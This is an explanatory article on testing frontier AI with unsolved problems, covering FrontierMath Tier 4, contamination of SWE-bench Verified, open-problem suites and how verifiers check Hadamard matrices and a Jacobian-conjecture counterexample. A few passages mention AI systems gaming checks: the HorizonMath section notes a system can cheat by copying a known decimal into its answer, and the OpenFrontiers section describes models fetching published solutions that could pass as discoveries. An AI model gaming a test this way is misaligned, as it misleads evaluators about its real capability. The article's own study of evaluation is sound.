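# Unsolved research problems as tests of frontier AI

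## What does it mean to test AI on a problem nobody has solved?

In most tests of artificial intelligence, as in school exams, the people who set the questions already know the answers. Since 2025, several research groups have built tests from questions that nobody can yet answer, including open conjectures in mathematics, unanswered questions in science and software bugs that no developer has fixed. A system that answers one of them correctly adds to human knowledge, but checking its answer is difficult because the people running the test have no known answer to compare it with.

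### The ordinary kind of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key and a scoring rule. Every system attempts the same set, and its score is the percentage it gets right. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, is a demanding example. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the test procedure. A model may reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

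Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI added it in July 2025, when models had begun to outgrow the three easier tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its fifty problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), each author spent a few weeks on research in their own specialty, then reduced the result to a question that a program could mark.

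The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put it at 6.3% five days later, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI had kept private. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for Astra in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier system had solved. Epoch AI, which had once suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, declared the tier saturated.

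Some of that climb came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped seven more, so the 38% and the 97.6% come from different sets of questions. But the repairs cannot explain much of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on any of the 19 faulty problems, the other 30 or so were sound, and in July 2025 the best model had solved at most three.

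A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require the leading models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems attainable. They measure the first condition with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much.

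By that standard, Tier 4 was arguably not saturated in September 2026, since OpenAI's comparison put Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, about 24 points behind Astra. But Astra, at 97.6%, had missed only one of the 41 private problems left after the repairs, so even a far better model could solve only one more.

A benchmark also becomes less useful through contamination, when an answer, or most of it, appears in a model's training data or in sources the model can look up. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on reported problems that the developers of open-source Python projects had already fixed. The model is given the report and the old code and has to write its own fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. But the projects and the developers' fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports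 tests of what three models had memorised. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix, including the new condition in the code. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Benchmarks are usually protected from leaks by keeping their problems secret, and this seems to have worked for FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. A leak would have raised the score on the 28 instead, though with so few problems the difference may be chance.

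Even when the answer key is secret, a model gets credit for a right answer however it reached it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote several Tier 4 problems, judged some early AI solutions valid but noted that they relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and Astra's method for it was close to his own.

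### Open problems as test items

An open problem, for the purposes of a test, is a precisely stated question with no known answer in the literature at the time. Such a question may already have been solved without the testers knowing. For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, dating from 1742 to 2025. A search of later papers found no complete solution to any of them, but a search can miss one. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions that had gone at least two years without a reply on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They accept that somebody may have answered one elsewhere.

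The most familiar kind of open problem in mathematics is a general conjecture to prove or refute. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking individual numbers can never prove it, because there are infinitely many of them, but a single exception would refute it.

Other problems require finding an object. One example, from Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have not found one. According to Epoch AI, a computer can check a candidate quickly, but no known technique, including large-scale search, can find a correct one. Problems like this, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check,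 have a generator-verifier gap.

When an unsolved problem has a record to beat, progress can be measured even if the problem remains unsolved. Mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and for more than a decade the smallest proven distance was 246. Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that lowered it to 186. According to the twin prime conjecture, the true figure is 2, which would leave room for further improvement.

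Outside mathematics, a test problem may be an empirical question, which reasoning alone cannot settle because the answer depends on data or an experiment. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) presents a registry of 423 real-world problems, some proposed by working scientists, engineers and clinicians, and selects 20 for a first release that includes biomedical discovery. Some of these are not strictly open, because the researchers already have the outcome and hide it from the system under test. Nie and colleagues gathered questions from a wider range of fields, including bioacoustics, history and mythology.

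The remaining kind is the unfixed bug, a fault that someone has reported but no developer has repaired. SWE-bench Verified contains only repaired bugs, because the tests used to check a model's fix come from the developers' repair. An unfixed bug has no repair that could supply tests or that a model could have memorised.

### What the examiners gain

An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, which is one reason Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) give in *FrontierMath Erdős* for building their benchmark on open conjectures. They consider it a more fundamental advantage that success on such problems directly measures whether AI can advance a field of research, not merely whether it can solve hard problems with known answers. They also discuss the limits of the protection against memorising, citing a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Contamination is a matter of degree.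 An open problem prevents a model from repeating a published solution, but the model may still combine published results in a new way. Much legitimate research does the same, and it can be hard to judge how much of a given solution was already in print. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, points out that the protection also lasts only until someone finds a solution, which can then leak into training data.

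Open problems also let a test go beyond what its examiners can solve. Every Tier 4 problem has an author who knew how to solve it, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes several hours of work and the hardest take several days. For its collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI asked contributors to guess how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. The lowest guess was one to four weeks, and the highest was three to ten years. Contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise, but even if the highest is only roughly right, it is far longer than anyone would spend writing an exam question.

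The answer to an unsolved problem can also be worth having. According to Nie and colleagues, exam questions in ordinary benchmarks can be very hard but are contrived, while questions from real users are realistic but mostly easy. A question that somebody asked because they wanted to know the answer, and that has gone unanswered for years, is likely to be both hard and realistic. But some answers are worth far more than others. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the ones AI has solved were obscure, forgotten until the website listed them, and solvable with straightforward variations on well-known techniques.

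### What they give up

Without an answer key, a person or an AI model has to judge each answer on its merits, and judges disagree. Li and colleagues had four AI models review the same 82 submissions from Astra. One judged 15 of the problems solved, another 13, and the other two 9 each. Mathematicians can avoid this disagreement by using Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If the Lean version of a conjecture matches the original, a proof that passes the check settles the conjecture, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand.

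Lacking an answer key is a smaller loss than it looks, because answer keys are themselves unreliable. The 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model had not consistently solved, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even a famous one may need only a small tweak to existing methods that everybody had missed. Solving it may therefore be a smaller achievement than the problem's reputation suggests, and a failed attempt gives little idea of how close the system came.

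Some items may have no solution. If no polynomial with the M23 symmetries exists, every system will fail on that item, and those failures will be indistinguishable from any others. Epoch AI aimed for problems that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, and left out requests for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians believe, such as Goldbach's. Adamczewski and Bloom still cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 10 to 40% of the collection is unsolvable, so 100% is a poor standard to measure scores against. Their own benchmark lets a system either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair item. The remaining risk is that a conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

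An open problem also works as a test only once, because later systems can look up a published solution. Epoch AI therefore removes solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems and accepts that the collection will yield no score for comparing models. It keeps solved problems in FrontierMath Erdős, but its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes to compare newer models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

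### Secret, unpublished and open

Two other kinds of test are easy to mistake for a test on open problems, but both use problems that people have already solved. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of hard problems that are new to the model but whose authors know the answers and keep them secret. The project First Proof (2026) uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose proofs they have not yet published or posted online. FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra has attempted all three.

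| Test | Who has a solution beforehand | What the system submits | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The problem's author, Epoch AI and, for some problems, OpenAI | An answer that a program compares with the key | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | The mathematicians who contributed the problem | A written proof for expert referees | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Nobody | A proof or disproof in Lean | 2 of 68 |

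The drop in the last row can't be attributed entirely to the problems being open. Bloom picked those 68 for their difficulty and importance from 652 unsolved problems on the website. The system also has to write its proof in Lean, which can mean rebuilding standard results that a journal paper would cite, and it has $300 to spend on each problem. It could find a correct argument and still run out of money before producing a version that Lean accepts.

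## How are unsolved problems collected into test suites?

Thomas Bloom picked the problems of FrontierMath Erdős by hand. Other suites rely on panels of mathematicians, votes by users of question-and-answer websites, or AI models that search the literature. The method matters because an open problem may be hard, or hardly anyone may have tried it. Whoever runs a suite also has to update it as people and AI systems solve its problems.

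### Problems proposed by mathematicians

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 pilot problems and expanded it to 50 by July 31. Working mathematicians propose problems, usually from their own research, and an editorial board of three (Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem must interest mathematicians for its own sake and must have resisted serious attempts. It also needs a verifier, a program that can check a proposed answer even though nobody knows the right one.

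The need for a verifier rules out much of mathematics. A program can check a constructed object, but not a claim that no such object exists. The collection includes a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture, a famous conjecture about four-dimensional shapes, but it could not have included proving the conjecture. Combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most checkable problems, are overrepresented.

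The board places each problem in one of four notability tiers:

- **Moderately Interesting:** somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this calibre as their typical output, though few people outside the subfield would pay attention.
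- **Major Advance:** the median mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn at least the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** the median mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it might rank among the best results of the year.

When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one so that it wouldn't have to downgrade a problem after it was solved. The ratings still depend on taste. In the board's comments, which Epoch AI published with the collection, Litt says he doesn't care for some of the problems and defers to specialists, and Bloom expects every mathematician to wonder why a few of them were included.

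Epoch AI retires solved problems. A problem that asks for an improvement on an existing record counts as solved once that record is beaten. The new record would be harder to interpret as a target because fewer people have tried to beat it.

### What happened to the list

The organisers have often revised the collection, and Epoch AI keeps a public log of the changes. They added two problems in February 2026. On March 5 they removed one that had an AI-generated solution, because they had decided that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

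Later in March, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first solve that Epoch counted. The problem came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had stated it as a conjecture in a 2019 paper with Paul Larson. The two had failed to solve it then and in several attempts since.

The problem concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, together with a list of groups of vertices, called edges. It contains a partition of size n if one can pick n vertices and some of the edges so that each picked vertex lies in exactly one picked edge. For example, a hypergraph with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and edges {1, 2} and {1, 3} has no partition larger than 2. Either edge alone gives a partition of size 2. Picking both edges also gives size 2, because vertex 1 lies in both and so cannot be picked.

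Brian's question is how many vertices a hypergraph can have if every vertex belongs to some edge and no partition is larger than n. The known constructions reach at least kₙ vertices, where k₁ = 1 and

kₙ = ⌊n/2⌋ + k₍⌊n/2⌋₎ + k₍⌊(n+1)/2⌋₎.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so k₂ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the example. To solve the problem, a system had to beat this bound by a constant factor. It had to supply an algorithm that takes n and builds a hypergraph with at least c × kₙ vertices, for some constant c greater than 1. The improvement had to take effect by n = 15.

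Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve the problem described in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. Brian confirmed the solution there and recalled wondering about the same approach, which had seemed hard to work out. Epoch AI then gave the problem to six other models, with four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 never did. This suggests that models became able to solve the problem between one generation and the next. But with only four attempts, a model that succeeds one time in four would still fail every attempt about a third of the time.

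On July 31 Epoch AI removed the problem, saying that in hindsight it had not met the minimum bar for notability. The lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one dated from 2019. In January Epoch AI had described the collection as essentially a preregistration of how interesting its problems were, so dropping one after an AI solved it looks like changing the standard after seeing the result. Brian's forecast held up better. Before the AI solved the problem, Brian had rated it moderately interesting, guessed that an expert would need one to three months, and expected a solution to appear in an ordinary specialist journal and probably raise further questions. Afterwards Brian planned to publish the solution, possibly with new work prompted by the AI's ideas.

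Epoch AI withdrew two other problems at the end of July because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing its string through itself once. Epoch AI had used this problem in January as its example of a Breakthrough. In September it withdrew another problem because any counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check. Epoch AI wants the collection to be a stable reference point for judging AI results, but five withdrawals in seven months have made it less stable than intended.

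The March announcement listed one solved problem in the Moderately Interesting tier and none in the higher tiers. Epoch AI has since removed that problem. Its log lists two later solves by name. Huang and colleagues, working with AI, solved the M23 problem, which Epoch AI had presented as a Major Advance, and on August 11 Epoch AI credited the solution to humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. An Anthropic researcher had reported that solution on behalf of three people and Claude. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems without naming them in the log, so the two named solves are not a full count.

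### Questions that nobody answered

Expert selection is slow and expensive. To build UQ, Nie and colleagues instead started with about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites and let the sites' users do much of the sorting. A question had to have gone two years without an answer, rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes, and meet minimum numbers of views and upvotes that varied with the size of the site. These rules left 33,916 questions, about 1% of the pool.

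Even these popular questions were often not hard. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each one and asked another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to judge the result. On average, o4-mini estimated a 51% chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and a 78% chance that an expert could solve the question. These are one model's estimates, but they suggest that many of the questions had gone unanswered only because nobody able to answer them had tried. The questions also differ in what makes them hard. Some of the science-fiction questions ask for the title of a book from a half-remembered plot, which takes more searching than reasoning.

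The researchers therefore kept a question only if o4-mini estimated that GPT-4o's answer had at most a 40% chance of being right and that experts had at most a 70% chance of solving it. The question also had to be clear, solvable in principle and objective. These filters cut the pool to 7,685 questions and lowered the average chance that GPT-4o was right to 14%. Human reviewers then chose the final 500, removing duplicates, off-topic posts and nearly trivial questions. For many sites, they took the top-ranked unanswered questions. A subset of 25 has much stricter popularity requirements, such as 2,000 views and 75 upvotes on the mathematics site.

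The researchers check whether a question is still open by looking for an answer that the asker has accepted on Stack Exchange or on UQ's own website. If they find one, they may replace the question with one of the more than 7,000 left over.

### Problems collected by AI

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, criticize UQ for its ambiguous questions and dependence on volunteers. Their own suite, HorizonMath, contains only mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. Codex and Claude Code, AI agents with web search, compiled a long list from journals, textbooks and preprints, and human experts narrowed it down. The researchers report that this was much cheaper than having experts write or find every problem. An earlier version had 101 problems, and the current one has 113, including ten with known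 solutions used for calibration.

One of the open problems is to find three Latin squares of order 10, which are ten-by-ten grids in which each digit appears once in every row and column. When any two of the grids are overlaid, the hundred cells must contain every ordered pair of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist.

Wang and colleagues sorted the unsolved problems into three levels: those likely solvable with known techniques, those that need significant new insight, and those whose solution could be a major breakthrough. They call these ratings subjective. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three problems at the lowest level. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved the same three and three at the middle level. No model has solved a problem at the top level.

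Unlike Epoch AI's collection, HorizonMath gives each model a percentage score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% by solving 13 problems, but seven of these were calibration problems that people had already solved. It solved six of the 103 other problems, or just under 6%. The three problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved earlier still counted towards GPT-5.6 Sol's score, although a later model may have seen an earlier model's solution in its training data.

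The AI model Gemini selected the problems in OEIS Open. Researchers at Google DeepMind gathered 2,649 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a volunteer-edited reference work on number sequences. They asked Gemini to choose 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. After dropping eight for technical reasons, they had Gemini translate the other 492 into Lean. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then turned the translations into a benchmark.

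Adamczewski concludes in *OEIS Open* that most of its conjectures have probably received little attention, whereas Epoch AI's own collection admits only problems that mathematicians have seriously tried to solve. One prolific author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside links or references. Gemini was also instructed to favour conjectures that suit automated proof, so a high score on OEIS Open would not show that AI can solve a typical open problem.

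### Checking that a problem is still open

Google DeepMind also maintains Formal Conjectures, a public library of mathematical statements in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. The others are solved problems and simpler statements, many of which help to test whether the definitions are right. Contributors draw on Bloom's website, the OEIS, Wikipedia, recent papers and older problem lists. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check each contribution. Google DeepMind occasionally runs its proof system AlphaProof on the library too. When AlphaProof proves or refutes an open conjecture, it is usually because the Lean version misstates the problem. The maintainers have corrected 291 misstatements of all kinds.

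*Formal Conjectures* labels each problem as open or solved, and its maintainers change the label when they learn of a solution. They also froze a set of 100 conjectures labelled open, so that models can be compared over time. They have since relabelled 17 of these as solved. Thirteen now have a machine-checked proof, and one follows from a newly solved related conjecture. The other three had never been open, because the literature already contained an answer. At least 3% of the labels in this set were wrong from the start, even though experts review the library. Labels also go out of date. *Formal Conjectures* uses the Hadamard matrix of order 668 to show how the library lists a first open case, but Epoch AI had already marked that problem as solved in August.

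Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) assembled the largest collection, *OpenFrontiers*, which has 12,151 records, 93% of them in mathematics, from 62 existing collections. They copy each source's claim about a problem's status, with a date, and warn that they have not checked it. They label 51% of the records "open" and 46% "unassessed", which means the source makes no current claim.

Yao and colleagues were stricter with a benchmark of 200 problems they built from this material. It combines 90 open problems with 110 that remained open into 2026 and now have solutions. When they reviewed an earlier 90-item version, they found six items in the wrong place. They removed two supposedly new solutions, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because it had been refuted. They moved the other four from the open part to the solved part because solutions had appeared during 2026.

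They tested seven AI models on 40 of the solved problems. No model solved more than seven of them without web access, but the best solved 27 with it. Across all the runs with web access, the models produced 181 correct solutions, and in 167 of those cases the model had first fetched a published solution. If the problems had still been labeled "open", these lookups would have counted as discoveries.

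The collections also overlap. The conjectures in OEIS Open are part of Formal Conjectures, and Yao and colleagues copied 93 of their 200 Lean statements from that library word for word. Both also include problems from Bloom's website, as does FrontierMath Erdős. A mistake in one collection can therefore spread to others, and good results on two of them may partly reflect the same problems.

### Who pays and who has access

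A grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supports FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI also sells access to the verifiers to help pay the mathematicians who write the problems. OpenAI, the only buyer so far, also funded the original FrontierMath, but Epoch AI says it develops Open Problems independently and is its sole owner.

Epoch AI has set conditions to keep a buyer from gaining an unfair advantage. It commits to offer everyone non-exclusive access on the same terms. A buyer must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor whenever a verifier accepts a solution, and all three share the right to publish it. Contributors remain free to work on their own problems. The conditions do not mention reporting failures, so the public may never learn how many attempts a success took.

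Epoch AI offers to run the verifier on solutions that people send in by email, so Wang and colleagues overstate the problem when they object that outsiders can check a solution only by paying. But a company that owns a copy of the verifier can test thousands of candidates automatically, which nobody can do by email. HorizonMath, OEIS Open and Formal Conjectures avoid this problem by making their checking tools public. Google DeepMind tests its own systems on Formal Conjectures, but its competitors can use the same statements and checks.

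| Suite | Source | Size | Selection rule | Type of check | After a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Working mathematicians | 50 on July 31, 2026 | Notable in the board's view; serious attempts have failed | Custom verifier for each problem | Epoch AI retires the problem |
| UQ | Stack Exchange | 500 | Popular, unanswered for two years, hard for GPT-4o | Screening by AI, then human review | The organisers may replace it |
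| HorizonMath | Research literature | 113, including 10 already solved | AI agents search, experts narrow down | Public verifiers | The problem has so far stayed in the score |
| Formal Conjectures | Websites, papers and problem lists | 1,642 open conjectures | Expressible in Lean; passes human review | Lean proof or disproof | New label; frozen sets keep the problem |
| OEIS Open | Encyclopedia of number sequences | 492 | Gemini's choice from 2,649, without famous ones | Lean proof or disproof | Later comparisons can leave it out |
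| OpenFrontiers benchmark | Existing problem collections | 90 open, 110 solved in 2026 | Status check and two reviews of the Lean version | Lean proof or disproof | The problem can move to the solved part |

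## How can a program check an answer nobody knew?

A program can check an answer that nobody knew in advance if the question states the properties a correct answer must have. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku without the printed solution by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. To build a test item like this, the examiner picks an open problem whose answer is a definite object, such as a grid of numbers or a polynomial, and writes a verifier that computes whether a candidate has the required properties. The verifier must run quickly even on large candidates, and finding the object must be beyond every known method, including trying candidates one by one on a large computer. A problem that meets both conditions has a generator-verifier gap.

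### Checking a Hadamard matrix

A Hadamard matrix of order n is an n-by-n grid H of 1s and −1s that satisfies the equation

HHᵀ = nI.

Here Hᵀ, the transpose, is H with its rows turned into columns, and I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. To compute each entry of HHᵀ, a program multiplies two rows of H place by place and adds the results. A row paired with itself always gives n, so the equation requires only that every pair of different rows give 0.

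Take this grid of order 4:

```
 1  −1  −1  −1
−1   1  −1  −1
−1  −1   1  −1
−1  −1  −1   1
```

The first two rows give (1)(−1) + (−1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The other five pairs also give 0, because any two rows differ in two places and agree in two. The product is therefore

```
4  0  0  0
0  4  0  0
0  0  4  0
0  0  0  4
```

which is 4I, so the grid is a Hadamard matrix. At this size, guessing would work too. There are 65,536 ways to fill a four-by-four grid with 1s and −1s, and 768 of them are Hadamard matrices, about one in 85.

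At order 668 the check is the same but longer. The grid has 222,778 pairs of rows, and each pair takes 668 multiplications, or about 149 million in all, which is little work for a computer. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes doing it on a phone with about 20 lines of Python. Guessing is hopeless because the grid has 446,224 entries, and the number of ways to fill it has more than 134,000 digits. Doubling the order makes the check about eight times as long, while each extra entry doubles the number of possible grids.

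Mathematicians narrow the search by looking only for matrices with a particular structure. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) analyses the order-668 matrix that three people and Claude found in August 2026. Order 668 had been the smallest unsettled case for about twenty years. Apart from a border four rows and four columns wide, the matrix is built from four sequences of 166 signs. Each sequence fills a block in which every row is the row above shifted by one place. In the general form of this construction, the corner of the border is the order-4 matrix checked above. The structure reduces the unknowns from 446,224 to 664, but that still leaves about 10²⁰⁰ combinations.

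The announcement gave matrices for order 668 and eleven other orders, but no account of how the team had found them. Egan and colleagues verified all twelve by multiplication and then had to work out their structure from the matrices themselves. Nechita was happy to see a theorem published as a grid of plus and minus signs, but accepts one complaint, that mathematicians can learn almost nothing from the matrix about the ideas behind it.

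### A counterexample short enough to post

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These take n numbers and return n numbers, each computed by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible locally, because nearby points go to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

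A counterexample must have a constant nonzero determinant and send two different points to the same place. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the challenge is to find one map with both properties. Either is easy to get alone. The map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and squaring sends both 1 and −1 to 1.

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted such a map in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. It takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers

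f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly instead of rounding to decimals, has two things to confirm. It first differentiates each of the three polynomials with respect to x, y and z, puts the nine results in a three-by-three grid and expands the determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. It then substitutes the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and gets (−1/4, 0, 0) each time. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, and so

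f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

A map that reversed this one would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, which is impossible, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Alpöge posted the map on a Sunday, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning in London, according to Fortune (2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated July 20, independently confirmed it in Isabelle, a proof-checking system similar to Lean.

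Brute force would probably never have found the map. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The map has degree seven, and the determinant of a typical map of that degree is a polynomial of degree 18. Such a polynomial has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant (Tao's post has 1,299, an arithmetic slip), and all of them must be zero. The three polynomials that make up a degree-seven map have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

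Tao also reworked an explanation that mathematicians had found after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. Alpöge's map is essentially this multiplication, restricted to a set of pairs equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. The explanation shows why the map sends three points to the same place, though it was not needed to verify the counterexample.

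### Algorithms, formulas and records

Some problems require a method that works for every whole number, and no program can test every number. Epoch AI therefore asks for an algorithm and runs it on a challenge set, a list of numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to succeed. The verifier can check each object the algorithm produces. If all pass, that is strong evidence of a general method, but the algorithm might still fail on a number outside the set. Epoch AI accepts evidence short of proof because this lets it include many more problems. One example is factoring certain very large integers within a time limit. Mathematicians believe this would take a general breakthrough, but a program that factored the test numbers in time would not have proved any general result.

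HorizonMath includes problems that ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far compute only as a decimal. In a classic example from the 1730s, Leonhard Euler found that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which is about 1.644934, is exactly π²/6. A program can check a proposed formula by evaluating it to many digits and comparing the result with a value computed separately.

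Even a very close match can be a coincidence. The number e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so they agree to more than 20 significant digits without being equal. An early HorizonMath paper, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), therefore treats a matching formula as a strong conjecture until somebody proves it. A system can also cheat by copying the known decimal into its answer or including a procedure that computes it numerically. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, HorizonMath relies on a language model to catch such answers, so part of its check is a judgement that may be wrong.

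Checking is easier when there is a record to beat. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models rewrite programs that build candidate objects. A scoring program measures each object, and the system keeps the best programs for further rewriting. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. A program can check the arrangement just by computing the distances between the spheres' centers.

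Records for elliptic curves can be checked in a similar way. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions it has in fractions. On a curve of rank 5, a geometric rule generates every solution from five independent ones and a finite number of special ones. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Given a curve and a list of solutions, a program can check that they satisfy the equation and are independent. This establishes only a minimum rank, because the curve may have further independent solutions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32 with a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's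 current limits* (2026).

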